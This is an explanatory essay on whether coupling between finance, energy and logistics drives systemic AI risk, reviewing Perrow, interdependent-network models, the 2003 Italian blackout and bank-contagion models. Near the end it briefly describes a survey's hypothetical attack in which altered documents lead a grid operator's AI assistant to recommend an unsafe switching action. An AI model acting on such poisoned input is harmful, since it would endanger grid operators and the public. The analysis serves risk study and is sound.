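# Cascading failures between finance, energy and logistics when AI makes the decisions

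## Systemic risk, coupling and the claim in dispute

Finance, energy and logistics depend on one another. Banks and exchanges run on electricity, power stations burn fuel that arrives by pipeline, rail or ship, and freight companies need fuel, credit and a working payment system. In all three sectors, software now makes decisions that people used to make. Some of that software consists of AI agents, which carry out a series of actions toward a goal with little supervision. People disagree about whether this combination could turn a local fault into a failure of several sectors at once, and about how large that danger is compared with the other dangers of AI.

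In *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay for Bloomberg, the journalist Gideon Lichfield (2025) imagined such a failure, the Great Agentic Cascade of July 2028. It begins with a minor bug at a company that manages traffic for many of the largest internet services. The services' AI agents start up servers at other cloud firms, where AI agents classify the flood of requests as a possible cyberattack, lock out new customers and slow the traffic of existing ones. Companies with servers on their own premises switch over to them, electricity demand jumps, and AI agents at the power utilities impose rolling blackouts. Millions of self-driving vehicles that rely on the cloud pull over and block the ambulances and fire engines behind them. Large financial institutions have procedures for staying out of the turmoil, but millions of small investors have set their trading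 agents to exploit unusual price swings, and the agents chase one another's trades. By the time a temporary shutdown of all markets and a huge effort by IT staff restore some order, hundreds of people have died and stock markets have lost trillions of dollars.

Each agent in the story does "exactly what it's meant to", in Lichfield's words, and the harm comes from how their actions combine. Safety engineers knew this pattern before AI agents existed. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) notes that accidents can result from parts that work properly but interact in unsafe ways.

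The story is fiction, and Lichfield grants that experts could quibble with the details. A real cascade has to get through every step in the chain, and the step from servers to blackouts looks like the weakest. If companies moved computing work from the cloud to their own machines, electricity demand would shift from place to place at least as much as it would grow.

### The terms

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system stops working, rather than just one of its parts. In banking, an example would be a week in which no bank can make payments, as opposed to the closure of a single bank. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, explains that the term comes from finance. The study extends it to cover slow damage as well, such as the political polarisation that it links to the ranking of posts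 on social media. Its example of sudden damage is a mistake in an AI-run power grid that causes a widespread blackout and brings society to a halt. The argument about coupling between sectors concerns sudden damage.

A cascade is a sequence in which one failure causes the next. Dobson writes in *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures* that cascades are dangerous because each failure weakens the system and makes further failures more likely. *Resilience to High Consequence Cascading Failures of Critical Infrastructure Networks* gives the example of the Texas winter storm of February 2021, when failures in natural gas production spread to gas-fired power stations, then to the wider grid, the water system and the petrochemical industry.

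Contagion is the spread of losses or distress from one institution to others through debts, shared holdings or loss of confidence. If a bank fails while owing money to a second bank, the second may be unable to pay a third.

Coupling is a link through which the state of one system changes the state of another, as when a power cut stops an electric railway. Engineers call a one-way link a dependency and a two-way link an interdependency. *Critical Infrastructure Logical Dependencies* (Petit and Lewis, 2015) takes these terms from a 2001 paper by Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly.

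In a common-cause failure, several systems fail together because they share a supplier, model, setting or shock, whereas in a cascade one system's failure causes the next. When the communications satellite Galaxy IV failed in 1998, most pagers in the United States stopped working, and card authorisations and cash machines were disrupted too, because they all relied on that satellite. The two kinds of failure can look alike from outside, since many things break on the same day, but they need different remedies. A barrier between two sectors may stop a cascade, but it doesn't protect them from the failure of a satellite they both use.

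### Tight and loose coupling

Most coupling is harmless most of the time. The best-known account of when it becomes dangerous comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia entry on the theory, describes a tightly coupled system as one in which work cannot wait, the steps come in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. The only buffers and substitutes are those the designers built in. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay, change the order, try another method or improvise. A university is loosely coupled because somebody can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled because nobody can isolate a failed component, and its failure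 makes other components fail.

Perrow paired coupling with a separate property, interactive complexity, by which he meant that failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex in this sense, whereas an assembly line is not, since a fault in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. At Three Mile Island four things went wrong, three of which had gone wrong before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Perrow expected a system that is both complex and tightly coupled to have a serious accident sooner or later, however hard people tried to prevent it, and in that sense he thought such accidents normal. He listed banking and marine transport among such systems, and his chart places power grids among tightly coupled systems.

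Automation affects coupling mainly through speed. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's 1984 book on a US government patient-safety site, defines a tightly coupled process as one that must finish within a certain period once it has started. A *Book Review* of the same work measures that time against "human thinking times", so a system whose parts affect one another slowly on that scale does not count as tightly coupled. By this standard, software can tighten a link without adding a new connection. If the staff of two firms used to take an hour to react to each other's orders and their AI agents now take a second, nobody has time to step in. Software can also loosen a link, for instance by finding a spare lorry in seconds when a human dispatcher would have needed the afternoon.

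Backups can make matters worse. Perrow cites Scott Sagan, who studied accidents in the US nuclear defence system and argued that redundancy may do more harm than good. Dulac and colleagues describe how, in 1966, a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Lichfield's cascade similarly spreads through the spare servers meant to protect each company from an outage.

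Dulac and colleagues find Perrow too pessimistic. They say he considers no engineering remedy except redundancy, though designers can also remove hazards, simplify systems and loosen coupling. They point to air traffic control, whose designers divided the sky into sectors that barely interact and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. The two sides are closer than this criticism suggests, since Perrow's entry also uses air traffic control as an example of decoupling and recommends decoupling for other risky systems. He differs from them mostly in how far he trusts companies and governments to pay for it.

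Perrow's later view of failures between systems matters more here than his pessimism about single plants. Before 1 January 2000, engineers feared that date errors would make computers fail all over the world and that the failures would feed on one another. Many computers did fail, but the faults in cash machines, card systems, power plants and traffic lights stayed separate. Perrow concluded that "the world is not as tightly coupled as many of us thought" and that his theory fits single hard-wired systems, which may be only loosely coupled to other systems. This is evidence against assuming that a failure in one system will bring down the others, but it is weaker than it looks because few cascades come with so much warning. Engineers had spent years on repairs, as Perrow says, and operators everywhere were watching for trouble that night.

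### Four routes between sectors

The simplest way for a failure to spread from one sector to another is for the second to need what the first produces. Gas-fired power stations need gas, and refrigerated warehouses need power. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, call this a physical interdependency when it runs both ways, as when a railway and a coal-fired power station each supply something the other needs. They use a separate class, cyber interdependency, for cases where the input is information, such as the data a computerised control system needs to run a grid. The two belong together when tracing a failure, because a missing input causes the damage in both. The damage can also spread beyond the first customer, since, as *Controlling Cascading Failure* observes, an outage may leave other infrastructures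 unable to deliver their normal service even though they have not malfunctioned themselves.

Two sectors can also fail together because they share a supplier, a model or a setting, even if neither passes anything to the other. This is a common-cause failure. The 2001 paper includes a class of this kind, but only for shared locations. For example, a power line and a fibre-optic cable may hang under the same road bridge. Traffic on the bridge does not affect the electricity or the data, but an accident that damages the bridge can cut off all three. A cloud provider that serves a bank, a utility and a port creates the same kind of risk without a shared location. So does an AI model that many firms rely on for similar decisions, a situation known as monoculture.

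Failures can also spread through prices and losses on balance sheets, even when all the machinery is working. A utility that has to buy fuel at a very high price may be unable to pay its lenders, and a lender in difficulty may cut off credit to a haulier that has never dealt with the utility. Losses can spread among investors through a fire sale, in which a fund that must raise cash sells an asset, the price falls, and other holders of the asset then have to sell too.

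The remaining route is an automatic response in one sector that changes conditions in another. In Lichfield's story, the cloud firms' agents restrict traffic because they detect what looks like an attack, and the restriction causes an emergency at the next company. Trouble can spread this way without any fault at the point where it crosses over, when a sound protective rule is applied to a situation its designers did not have in mind.

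Rinaldi and colleagues (2001) would put both the balance-sheet route and the automatic-response route into their last class, logical interdependency, which covers any mechanism that is not physical, cyber or geographic. In their example, cheap petrol sends holidaymakers onto the roads and causes congestion, which they attribute to human decisions. They also liken logical interdependency to a control scheme that connects an agent in one infrastructure to an agent in another, a description that fits the 2028 story fairly well. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) compares several other classifications that include logical, procedural or societal links. A study of AI has good reason to split the class, because losses on a balance sheet can take days or months to arrive and the defence against them is capital, while an automatic response can arrive in less than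 a second and the defence is a better setting or a pause.

### The claim and its rivals

Lichfield argues that the risk from agentic AI lies less in an agent that does a bad job for its owner than in a cascade among millions of agents, like a stock-market flash crash that could run through "all networked systems in the world". The claim in dispute is the more general one that coupling between sectors is the main driver of systemic risk from AI. This is much stronger than saying that AI could help a failure cross from one sector to another, because it ranks coupling above all other drivers. It could therefore be false even if such failures happen.

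The claim is also ambiguous about what counts as coupling. If sectors are coupled whenever they share a cloud provider, the claim covers nearly every large outage and is much easier to defend. On a stricter reading, a change in one sector has to cause a change in another, and a shared provider is a rival explanation for why they failed together.

There are several alternatives to the strict version of the claim. One is that the main danger comes from relying on a few shared suppliers and models, whose failure can disrupt many sectors at once without any cascade. Another is that the main danger lies within single sectors, above all finance, where automated decisions could do enormous harm even if it never spread to other sectors. Many reports on the risks of AI agents are mainly about deliberate attacks by people who use agents as weapons or take over other people's agents. An older and more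 famous fear is that a superintelligent AI system will pursue harmful goals of its own. Some people worry most about gradual harm from lost jobs, misinformation and decisions that nobody can explain.

Real failures can help to choose between these views if the same three questions are asked of each. The first is what route the trouble took. A blackout that closes banks, a faulty update that stops banks and airlines on the same morning, and a fuel bill that ruins a utility may all be reported as cascades, but only some of them support the strict claim.

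Judging what automation changed means asking whether the same event would have happened under human control and, if so, whether it would have been slower, smaller or easier to reverse. Much of the automation in critical systems, such as a relay that disconnects equipment when the voltage drops, follows a fixed rule. This is very different from an AI-mediated decision, meaning one that an AI system makes, or one that it proposes and a person rarely changes. Evidence about relays therefore applies only in part to AI agents. A relay does the same thing every time, so engineers can test it in advance, which is much harder with an agent that may respond differently to the same situation.

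The last question is what stopped the cascade. Sometimes a person intervened, or a circuit breaker did, which is a rule that halts trading or another automated process when a limit is passed. Sometimes there was enough slack to absorb the failures, and sometimes they continued until little was left to fail. Perrow saw a dilemma in how to control such systems. Tight coupling calls for central control, because events move fast and only the top of an organisation sees the whole system, while complexity calls for local control, because only the people on the spot can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Between sectors, there is mostly no central control. *Resilience to High Consequence Cascading Failures of Critical Infrastructure Networks* notes that no single system operator was responsible in Texas in 2021.

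## A power grid and its communications network: models of interdependent networks

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2010) is the best-known mathematical argument that coupling is dangerous. It showed that two networks that depend on each other can collapse suddenly and completely after damage that either one would survive alone. Its main example is a power grid and the communications network that controls it, where the power stations supply electricity to the servers that send them instructions. Researchers who later included more of the engineering in such models found that the same coupling can make a grid safer.

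### How the model works

The model has two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes. For example, A's nodes could be power stations linked by power lines, and B's nodes could be communications servers. Each node has one partner in the other network and fails as soon as that partner fails. To work, a node must also belong to its network's giant component, the large connected cluster that spans the network. A group of nodes cut off from this cluster stops working even if all its nodes are intact.

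A run starts by removing randomly chosen nodes from A, which makes their partners in B fail too. Removing a node also removes its links, so A breaks into pieces, and every node outside the largest piece fails along with its partner. These failures cut off other nodes in B from the main cluster. Those nodes and their partners in A then fail, and A breaks up further. The failures pass back and forth until the surviving nodes are connected to one another within each network, or until no large cluster remains. The process can last for many rounds because the two networks are wired differently. Neighbouring power stations in A may depend on servers scattered all over B, so the loss of one compact piece of A can cause failures in many parts of B.

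Buldyrev and colleagues illustrated the process on a map of Italy, linking each server to the nearest power station. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010), a review that shares the *Nature* paper's title and several of its authors, describes the steps. The loss of one power station shuts down four servers, and three more servers are disconnected from the rest of their network. More power stations then shut down, and in the end more than half of the system has failed.

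### Two random networks with four links per node

The model has an exact solution when both networks are very large and the links within each are random, with an average of k links per node. Let p be the share of nodes left after the initial damage, and P the share still working after the cascade ends.

A pair of partners is still working at the end if it meets three conditions. It must have survived the initial damage, which has probability p. The partner in A must have at least one link to a node of A that is still working, and the partner in B must have at least one such link in B. In a random network, the number of links from a node to working nodes follows a Poisson distribution with mean kP. The chance of having no such link is therefore exp(−kP), and the chance of having at least one is 1 − exp(−kP). Since the two networks have independent wiring, the probabilities multiply:

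P = p(1 − exp(−kP))²

For a single network only one connection matters, so the same reasoning gives P = p(1 − exp(−kP)), without the square.

Zero is always a solution of both equations, and a network survives only if there is also a nonzero solution. For a single network, the right-hand side is close to pkP when P is small, so a nonzero solution exists if pk is greater than 1. This solution shrinks smoothly to zero as p falls towards 1/k. With k = 4, a single network fails when p reaches 0.25, and by then its working part has already shrunk to almost nothing.

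Because of the square, however, the right-hand side for the coupled pair is close to p(kP)² when P is very small, and this is much smaller than P. A small working cluster therefore can't sustain itself, because too few nodes have a connection to it in both networks. The collapse is abrupt because the working part can exist only if it is large.

Substituting z = kP turns the equation into pk = z/(1 − exp(−z))². The right-hand side has a minimum of 2.4554, which it reaches at z = 1.2564. If pk is lower than that, the only solution is P = 0. Buldyrev and colleagues therefore put the threshold at p = 2.4554/k, where the working share is 1.2564/k. With k = 4, the working share drops from about 0.31 to zero when p falls below about 0.61.

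| Nodes left after the initial damage (k = 4) | Still working at the end, single network | Still working at the end, coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 84% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 40% | 26% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

At 90% the coupling makes little difference, so an operator who had seen only small disturbances would have no reason to suspect that the pair was much more fragile than either network alone.

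The collapse also takes time. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in a preprint with the same title as the *Nature* paper, give a formula for the size of the working cluster after each round. With k = 4 and 60% of the nodes left, just below the threshold, the cluster falls to 53% of the original nodes in the first round, 43% in the second and 39% in the third. In each round from the fifth to the eleventh, it loses at most about two percentage points, and the cascade appears to be about to stop. Then the losses speed up again, and the cluster disappears in the fifteenth round.

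Buldyrev and colleagues also found that coupled networks with hubs, a few nodes that have very many links, are more fragile than coupled networks without hubs that have the same average number of links. This is because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fails when that node does. A single network with hubs, by contrast, withstands random damage well.

### The Italian blackout of 28 September 2003

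In their *Nature* paper, Buldyrev and colleagues cite the blackout that hit most of Italy in September 2003 as a real case of this process. They write that the shutdown of power stations caused failures in the internet communication network, "which in turn caused further breakdown of power stations".

The official inquiry for UCTE, the association of grid operators in continental Europe, describes a cascade within the power grid. According to its *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), the cascade began at 03:01, when current jumped from a heavily loaded Swiss line to a tree and the line disconnected. A protective device blocked attempts to reconnect it because the electrical conditions at its two ends had drifted too far apart. The load moved to other lines, one of which could carry the extra current for only about 15 minutes before it sagged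 too low. The Swiss operators didn't know about this limit. Ten minutes after the first fault, they phoned Rome to ask for a cut of 300 megawatts in Italy's imports. The Italian operator took another ten minutes to make the cut, and it wasn't enough. At 03:25 the overloaded line also failed after current jumped from it to a tree.

Italy was importing about a quarter of its power. Within about 12 seconds, protective devices disconnected its remaining links to the rest of Europe. Automatic systems then shut down pumps and cut off some customers to reduce demand, but power plants also disconnected one after another, and the grid collapsed two and a half minutes after the separation. *The Italian 2003 blackout* (Berizzi, 2004) also notes that the automatic cuts were too small to balance supply and demand. UCTE gives four main reasons for the blackout, and none of them is a communications failure.

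The blackout spread to other sectors. *Analysing the Causes of the Italian and Swiss Blackout, 28th September 2003* (Johnson) reports that it affected more than 56 million people and trapped 30,000 on trains. Mobile phone masts lost power, and parts of the internet went down as backup batteries failed or ran out. The evidence that communications failures harmed the grid in turn concerns the repair. *Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models* (Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2008), which the *Nature* paper cites for the event, says that communications failures hampered the restoration of power. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) points out that this made the blackout longer, which is different from making it spread. The blackout that motivated the model is therefore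 weak evidence for the model's central mechanism, in which failures pass back and forth between the two networks and take down more of both each time.

Automation had mixed effects that night. Once the second line had failed, the protective devices acted much too fast for anyone to intervene, but in the 24 minutes before that, people responded too slowly. Italy was using about 3,500 megawatts to pump water uphill for storage, and UCTE says that shutting down those pumps was the right response to the loss of the first line. Software programmed with the 15-minute limit and authorized to stop the pumps might well have prevented the blackout. Italy's separation protected the rest of Europe, where automatic frequency control coped with the sudden surplus of power. Inside Italy the cascade continued until the grid was down, and power did not return to all of Sicily until 21:40.

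### Partial dependence

In the original model, every node fails the moment its partner does. Real equipment often has some protection against this, such as an emergency generator at a server site. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, therefore let only some nodes in each network depend on the other.

Suppose every node of B needs a partner in A, but only a share q of A's nodes need a partner in B. In the fully coupled case, the square in the equation comes from multiplying the chance of being connected in A by the chance of being connected in B, and the two shrink together. If q is small, A stays largely connected while B declines. The chance for A then hardly changes, so the square in effect disappears and B shrinks gradually, as a single network would.

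For two random networks with the same average number of links, Parshani and colleagues calculated that the change comes at q = 0.208, so B collapses abruptly if more than about 21% of A's nodes depend on it and shrinks gradually if fewer do. By their formula, with k = 4 and q at that value, B is destroyed when A loses about 54% of its nodes, compared with 39% when the dependence is complete. When the coupling is weak, failures still pass between the networks in rounds, but they don't cause a sudden collapse.

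How much backup batteries help depends on the shape of the networks. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) replaces the random networks with square lattices, where each node links only to its neighbours. A single lattice breaks up gradually, when about 59% of its nodes are left. A fully coupled pair breaks up at about 83%, and the collapse is abrupt if the lattices depend on each other at all. Neither model is a realistic power grid, but most power lines also connect nearby places, so a few batteries may add less protection than the random networks suggest.

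### Links that share the load

In these models, a link between networks can only do harm because it transmits only failure. *Percolation in Interdependent and Interconnected Networks* (2011) distinguishes these dependency links from links through which two networks complement each other. For example, neighbouring power grids build connections so that each can draw power from the other in an emergency.

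Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, studied the effects of such connections with a sandpile model. Grains of sand, which represent load, drop one at a time on random nodes. Each node's capacity equals its number of links. A full node topples and passes one grain to each neighbour, which may then topple too. A small proportion of the grains vanish as they move, so the sand doesn't build up forever. Most of the resulting avalanches are small and a few are very large, a pattern also found in records of blackouts.

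In their main simulation, Brummitt and colleagues used two million grains of sand and two random networks of 2,000 nodes each. Every node had three links within its own network, and the researchers varied the share of nodes that also had a link to the other network. As this share rose from 0.1% to about 7.5%, the chance that an avalanche would topple more than half of a given network fell by about 70%, because the neighbouring network usually absorbed the excess load. Beyond 7.5% the risk rose again, because load came back across the links more easily and each new link raised the capacity of the nodes at its ends, which left more sand in the system to feed an avalanche.

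The best number of links for one network is not the best for both together. The largest avalanches across the whole system grew with more links between the networks. Most of that growth came from the added capacity, since the largest avalanches hardly grew when Brummitt and colleagues turned internal links into external ones instead of adding new ones. The best number of links also differs between unequal networks. When the nodes of one network had three internal links and those of the other had four, the weaker network was safest with about 5% of its nodes linked to the other, and the stronger with about 30%. Models of debts between banks have a similar trade-off between sharing losses and spreading them.

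Brummitt and colleagues also ran the model on two real grids in the southeastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and only eight lines between them. Increasing the number of connecting lines from zero to eight and then to sixteen made the largest cascades within a single grid smaller, so by this measure the two grids had too few connections.

The researchers acknowledge that sand doesn't follow the laws that govern electric current. The finding is also less useful for links between sectors than for links within one, because the reservoir effect needs two networks that carry the same thing. A neighbouring grid can take surplus load and a rival haulier can take stranded freight, but a bank can't take surplus load from a power station.

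### Models with real power flows

When a power line fails, its current spreads over every parallel path, including distant ones, so the next line to fail may be hundreds of miles away. Topological models don't represent this because they include only which nodes connect to which.

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared a largely topological measure of vulnerability with simulated blackouts. They took data on 40 areas of the grid that serves the eastern United States, each with 336 to 1,473 nodes, and removed up to ten nodes at a time, either at random or in a deliberate order. For each case, they calculated the share of generators that the average node could no longer reach. They also simulated the resulting blackout with a model that recalculates power flows after each failure,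 disconnects overloaded lines and cuts demand where supply falls short.

The measures showed similar trends on average but agreed poorly on individual cases. Their correlation was 0.48 across all simulations, but only 0.21 for random failures, the kind of damage Buldyrev and colleagues modeled. Many disturbances that cut off less than 10% of the generators led to very large blackouts. Hines and colleagues also checked a topological study that had alarmed officials and journalists by suggesting that attacks on lightly used parts of a grid could do disproportionate harm. In their simulations, losing the ten nodes with the least traffic blacked out 5% of demand on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 72% for the ten busiest.

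The number of links in real grids also suggests that random networks are a poor substitute for them. Two coupled random networks need an average of at least 2.4554 links per node to have any working part, even before damage. The Italian high-voltage network that Rosato and colleagues mapped has 310 nodes and 361 lines, or about 2.3 links per node, since each line counts for both nodes it joins. The Polish grid data that Korkali and colleagues used have about 2.4. By the formula for random networks, neither grid could work if it depended fully on a communications network of the same kind. Engineers place lines so that every substation has a connection, whereas a random network with so few links leaves many nodes isolated. The formula's thresholds therefore can't be used as estimates for a real grid.

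Korkali, Hines and colleagues tested the effect of coupling the two networks. They used data for the Polish grid, which has 2,383 nodes, and made a matching communications network by copying the grid and rewiring 10% of the links. They then knocked out a random 5% of the nodes 1,000 times and counted how often at least half of the demand still had power at the end. They repeated this for different levels of coupling, from no links between the networks to a link at every node.

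Communications do something useful in their simulations. Once per simulated minute, a control centre collects measurements from every node it can reach, works out the smallest cuts in demand and generation that would relieve the overloaded lines, and sends out the instructions. Korkali and colleagues tried three assumptions about how failures cross between the networks:

- In the "Ideal" version, communications equipment has perfect backup power and never fails because of a blackout. More coupling made the grid more robust.
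- In the "Intermediate" version, the chance that a communications node fails equals the share of local demand that has lost power. More coupling again made the grid more robust, though less so.
- In the "Vulnerable" version, the failure of a communications node also shuts down the generators and customers at the matching point on the grid. More coupling made the grid more fragile.

When Korkali and colleagues ran the model of Buldyrev and colleagues on the same pair of networks, more coupling always did harm. They consider the "Vulnerable" version unrealistic, because grid operators have their own control networks, nearly always with batteries, and a power station that loses contact with the control centre normally keeps running on its local controls. Unlike Brummitt and colleagues, they found no ideal intermediate level of coupling; the best choice was always full coupling or none.

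The opposing evidence also comes from a simulation, and its control centre is close to perfect. It has correct measurements from every node it can reach, solves the problem every minute, and never sends a harmful instruction. With such a controller, it isn't surprising that more connections help as long as they can't spread much damage. The finding is best read as a counterexample to the general claim that coupling makes systems fragile.

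### Where AI-made decisions fit

These studies differ mainly on what happens to a node when its partner fails, and on whether the link between them is useful while both are working. The same questions apply to a power station, port or payment system that takes its instructions from AI.

If the equipment returns to safe local settings or staff take over when the AI system stops, the situation resembles the "Intermediate" version of Korkali and colleagues' model, and the connection may well reduce risk. If no one can still do the work by hand, losing the AI system stops the operation at once, as in Buldyrev and colleagues' model. A company can move from the first situation to the second without adding any connections, by letting its manual procedures lapse.

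AI systems can also fail by continuing to run while giving bad instructions, which none of these models includes. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security risks in critical infrastructure, describes a hypothetical case in which an attacker alters documents that a grid operator's AI assistant draws on. The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and an operator under time pressure accepts it. Other tools then reuse the false information. In the simulations of Korkali and colleagues, a node either receives good instructions or receives none. If some instructions were harmful, each extra link to the control centre would be one more place where they could take effect, and full coupling might no longer be the safest choice.

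The simpler models largely leave out speed, and therefore the difference between tight and loose coupling. In the model by Buldyrev and colleagues, the cascade proceeds in rounds, and its final size is the same whether a round takes a second or a day.

The models also give each node its own partner, whereas thousands of nodes may rely on one AI model. Thapa and colleagues warn that common models and synchronised automation can let failures spread along routes that maps of physical dependencies don't show. In the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, the failure of a shared supplier would mainly be a much larger initial shock. With four links per node, the coupled pair survives the random loss of 38% of its nodes, and independent faults will almost never disable that many at once. A faulty update to an AI model that ran 40% of the nodes could disable them all in one step, and the dependence between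 the networks would then bring down the rest.

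## Banks that owe each other money: models of financial contagion

In the grid models, a node fails as soon as its partner does. A bank whose borrower fails, however, fails only if its loss is larger than its capital, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. Models of financial contagion therefore have to track how much each bank loses as well as which banks fail. Economists use them to study whether debts between banks make a financial system safer or more dangerous, which depends heavily on the size of the first loss.

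### Clearing a network of debts

*Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (Eisenberg and Noe, 2001) works out what each firm in a group can pay when the firms owe one another money and some can't pay in full. The model follows the usual rules of bankruptcy. A firm's owners get nothing until its creditors are paid in full, and a firm that can't pay in full pays all its creditors the same fraction of what it owes them.

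Take three banks, with all amounts in millions of dollars. Bank A has 90 in outside loans (loans to households and firms), and it owes 40 to its depositors and 40 to Bank B, so its capital is 10. Bank B has 44 in outside loans plus the 40 that A owes it. It owes 40 to its depositors and 40 to Bank C, so its capital is 4. Bank C has 42 in outside loans plus the 40 that B owes it. It owes 80 to its depositors, so its capital is 2.

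Suppose 30 of A's outside loans become worthless. A has 60 left to meet debts of 80, so it pays 75 cents on the dollar and B gets 30 instead of 40. The loss of 10 exceeds B's capital. B has 74 to meet debts of 80, so C gets 37 instead of 40. This loss of 3 exceeds C's capital, and C's depositors lose 1. All three banks have failed, although the loss shrank at each step. With another 8 in outside loans, B would have had capital of 12, absorbed its loss and paid C in full.

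In this model the total loss is the original 30, and the failures that follow only change who bears it. The total grows only if failure is itself costly, for example because of legal fees or a hurried sale of assets. The last column of the table assumes that each failure destroys a further 12.

| | B has capital of 12 | B has capital of 4 | B has capital of 4 and each failure costs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
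| Loss passed from A to B | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Loss passed from B to C | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Losses of all depositors | 10 | 14 | 50 |
| Banks that fail | A | A, B and C | A, B and C |
| Total loss | 30 | 30 | 66 |

With these failure costs, capital of 12 would no longer save B. It would need at least 16.

The three banks form a chain, so we can work through them in order. Real debts also run in circles. If C owed money to A, A's payment would depend on C's, which would depend on B's, which would depend on A's. The general condition for each bank i is

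pᵢ = min(dᵢ, cᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼᵢ pⱼ)

where pᵢ is what the bank pays in total, dᵢ is what it owes, cᵢ is the value of its outside assets after the shock, and aⱼᵢ is the share of bank j's debts that it owes to bank i. Eisenberg and Noe proved that some set of payments always satisfies all these conditions at once, and that under mild assumptions there is only one. One way to find it is to assume that every bank pays in full, work out which banks can't, lower their payments, and repeat until nothing changes.

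In special cases, the clearing model has several solutions, meaning more than one consistent set of payments. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) gives the example of two banks that owe each other the same amount and have only enough cash for their other creditors. Both survive if both pay, but both default if neither does, even though neither has lost anything. Besting, Hoefer and Huth (2026) published a fast way to find the lowest consistent set of payments, which is the worst case, in versions of the model that include the costs of default.

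### Dense networks and the size of the shock

Economists have disagreed about whether it is safer for a bank to have many creditors. With more creditors, each bears a smaller part of any loss, but the loss reaches more banks. Acemoglu and colleagues showed that both sides can be right. They compared different arrangements of the same total debts, including a ring, in which each bank owes everything to one other bank, and a complete network, in which each bank owes equal amounts to all the others. Every bank has a small surplus after paying its depositors and other senior creditors, who are paid before other banks. The best arrangement depends on whether the loss exceeds the banks' combined surplus.

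Suppose ten banks each have a surplus of 5 and owe one another enough to pass on large losses. The threshold is 50. If one bank loses 42, it covers 5 and passes on 37. In the complete network, the other nine banks split the 37, losing about 4.1 each, and none of them fails. In the ring, the next bank takes the whole 37, covers 5 and passes on 32, and eight banks, including the first, fail before the loss is absorbed.

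If the first bank loses 60 instead, each of the other nine in the complete network loses about 6.1, and all ten banks fail. All ten also fail in the ring. It is now safer to split the banks into groups that owe each other very little. With two separate groups of five, one group fails, its depositors bear the losses that its banks can't cover, and the other group survives.

The threshold falls if several banks are in trouble at once. When two of the ten suffer a loss, the limit is 25 each, so a loss of 42 at both would bring down the complete network, which easily survived the same loss at one bank. Dense lending might therefore absorb a mistake in one bank's credit model but spread the damage from a common-cause failure, such as a mistake in a model that many banks use.

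*Contagion in financial networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2010) describes financial systems as "robust-yet-fragile": contagion is unlikely but can be extremely widespread when it occurs. The simulation, detailed in an earlier draft, has 1,000 banks with random loans between them. Loans to other banks make up 20% of each bank's assets, and capital is 4% of assets. In each run, one random bank loses all its outside assets and its creditors recover nothing. A bank that has lent equally to four others fails if one of them defaults, because it loses 5% of its assets, which is more than its capital. A bank that has lent equally to ten loses only 2% and survives unless at least two more of its borrowers default.

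When banks had an average of three or four such loans, about 80% of the shocks brought down more than 5% of the system. With more than eight loans per bank, this happened at most five times in 1,000 runs, but each time it did, every bank failed. Most shocks die out in a dense network because few banks are vulnerable to a single default. Once enough banks have failed, however, well-connected banks have several failed borrowers at once, so their many links no longer protect them.

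Gai and Kapadia warn that the financial system's resilience to fairly large shocks before 2007 was not a reliable guide to its future resilience. The coupled grid and communications network could mislead in the same way, since it behaved much like a single network until the damage reached a threshold. A recession that reduces every bank's capital also makes contagion more likely, even if no new links form between banks.

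The assumption that creditors recover nothing is harsh. In the three-bank example, B lost only 10 of the 40 that A owed it. When Gai and Kapadia let creditors recover part of their money, contagion became less likely, but the overall pattern remained.

### Integration and diversification

Banks can become more connected by depending more on one another in total, or by spreading the same dependence over more partners. *Financial Networks and Contagion* (Elliott, Golub and Jackson, 2014) calls the first change integration and the second diversification, and finds that they have different effects.

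In their model, organisations own parts of one another, and an organisation whose value falls below a threshold immediately loses more. For instance, an airline that can't pay for fuel has to ground its planes and also loses new bookings. Elliott and colleagues cite the Spanish airline Spanair, which stopped flying in 2012. The extra loss from crossing the threshold keeps the cascade going, as the failure costs do in the three-bank example.

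In a simulation of 100 organisations, each half owned by the others, one organisation chosen at random lost all its assets. An organisation failed if it lost more than 7% of its value. When each had about three owners or fewer within the system, less than 20% failed on average, because most organisations had no chain of ownership connecting them to the first failure. The cascades were large when each had roughly five to fifteen owners. They became smaller with more owners, because no organisation depended much on any other.

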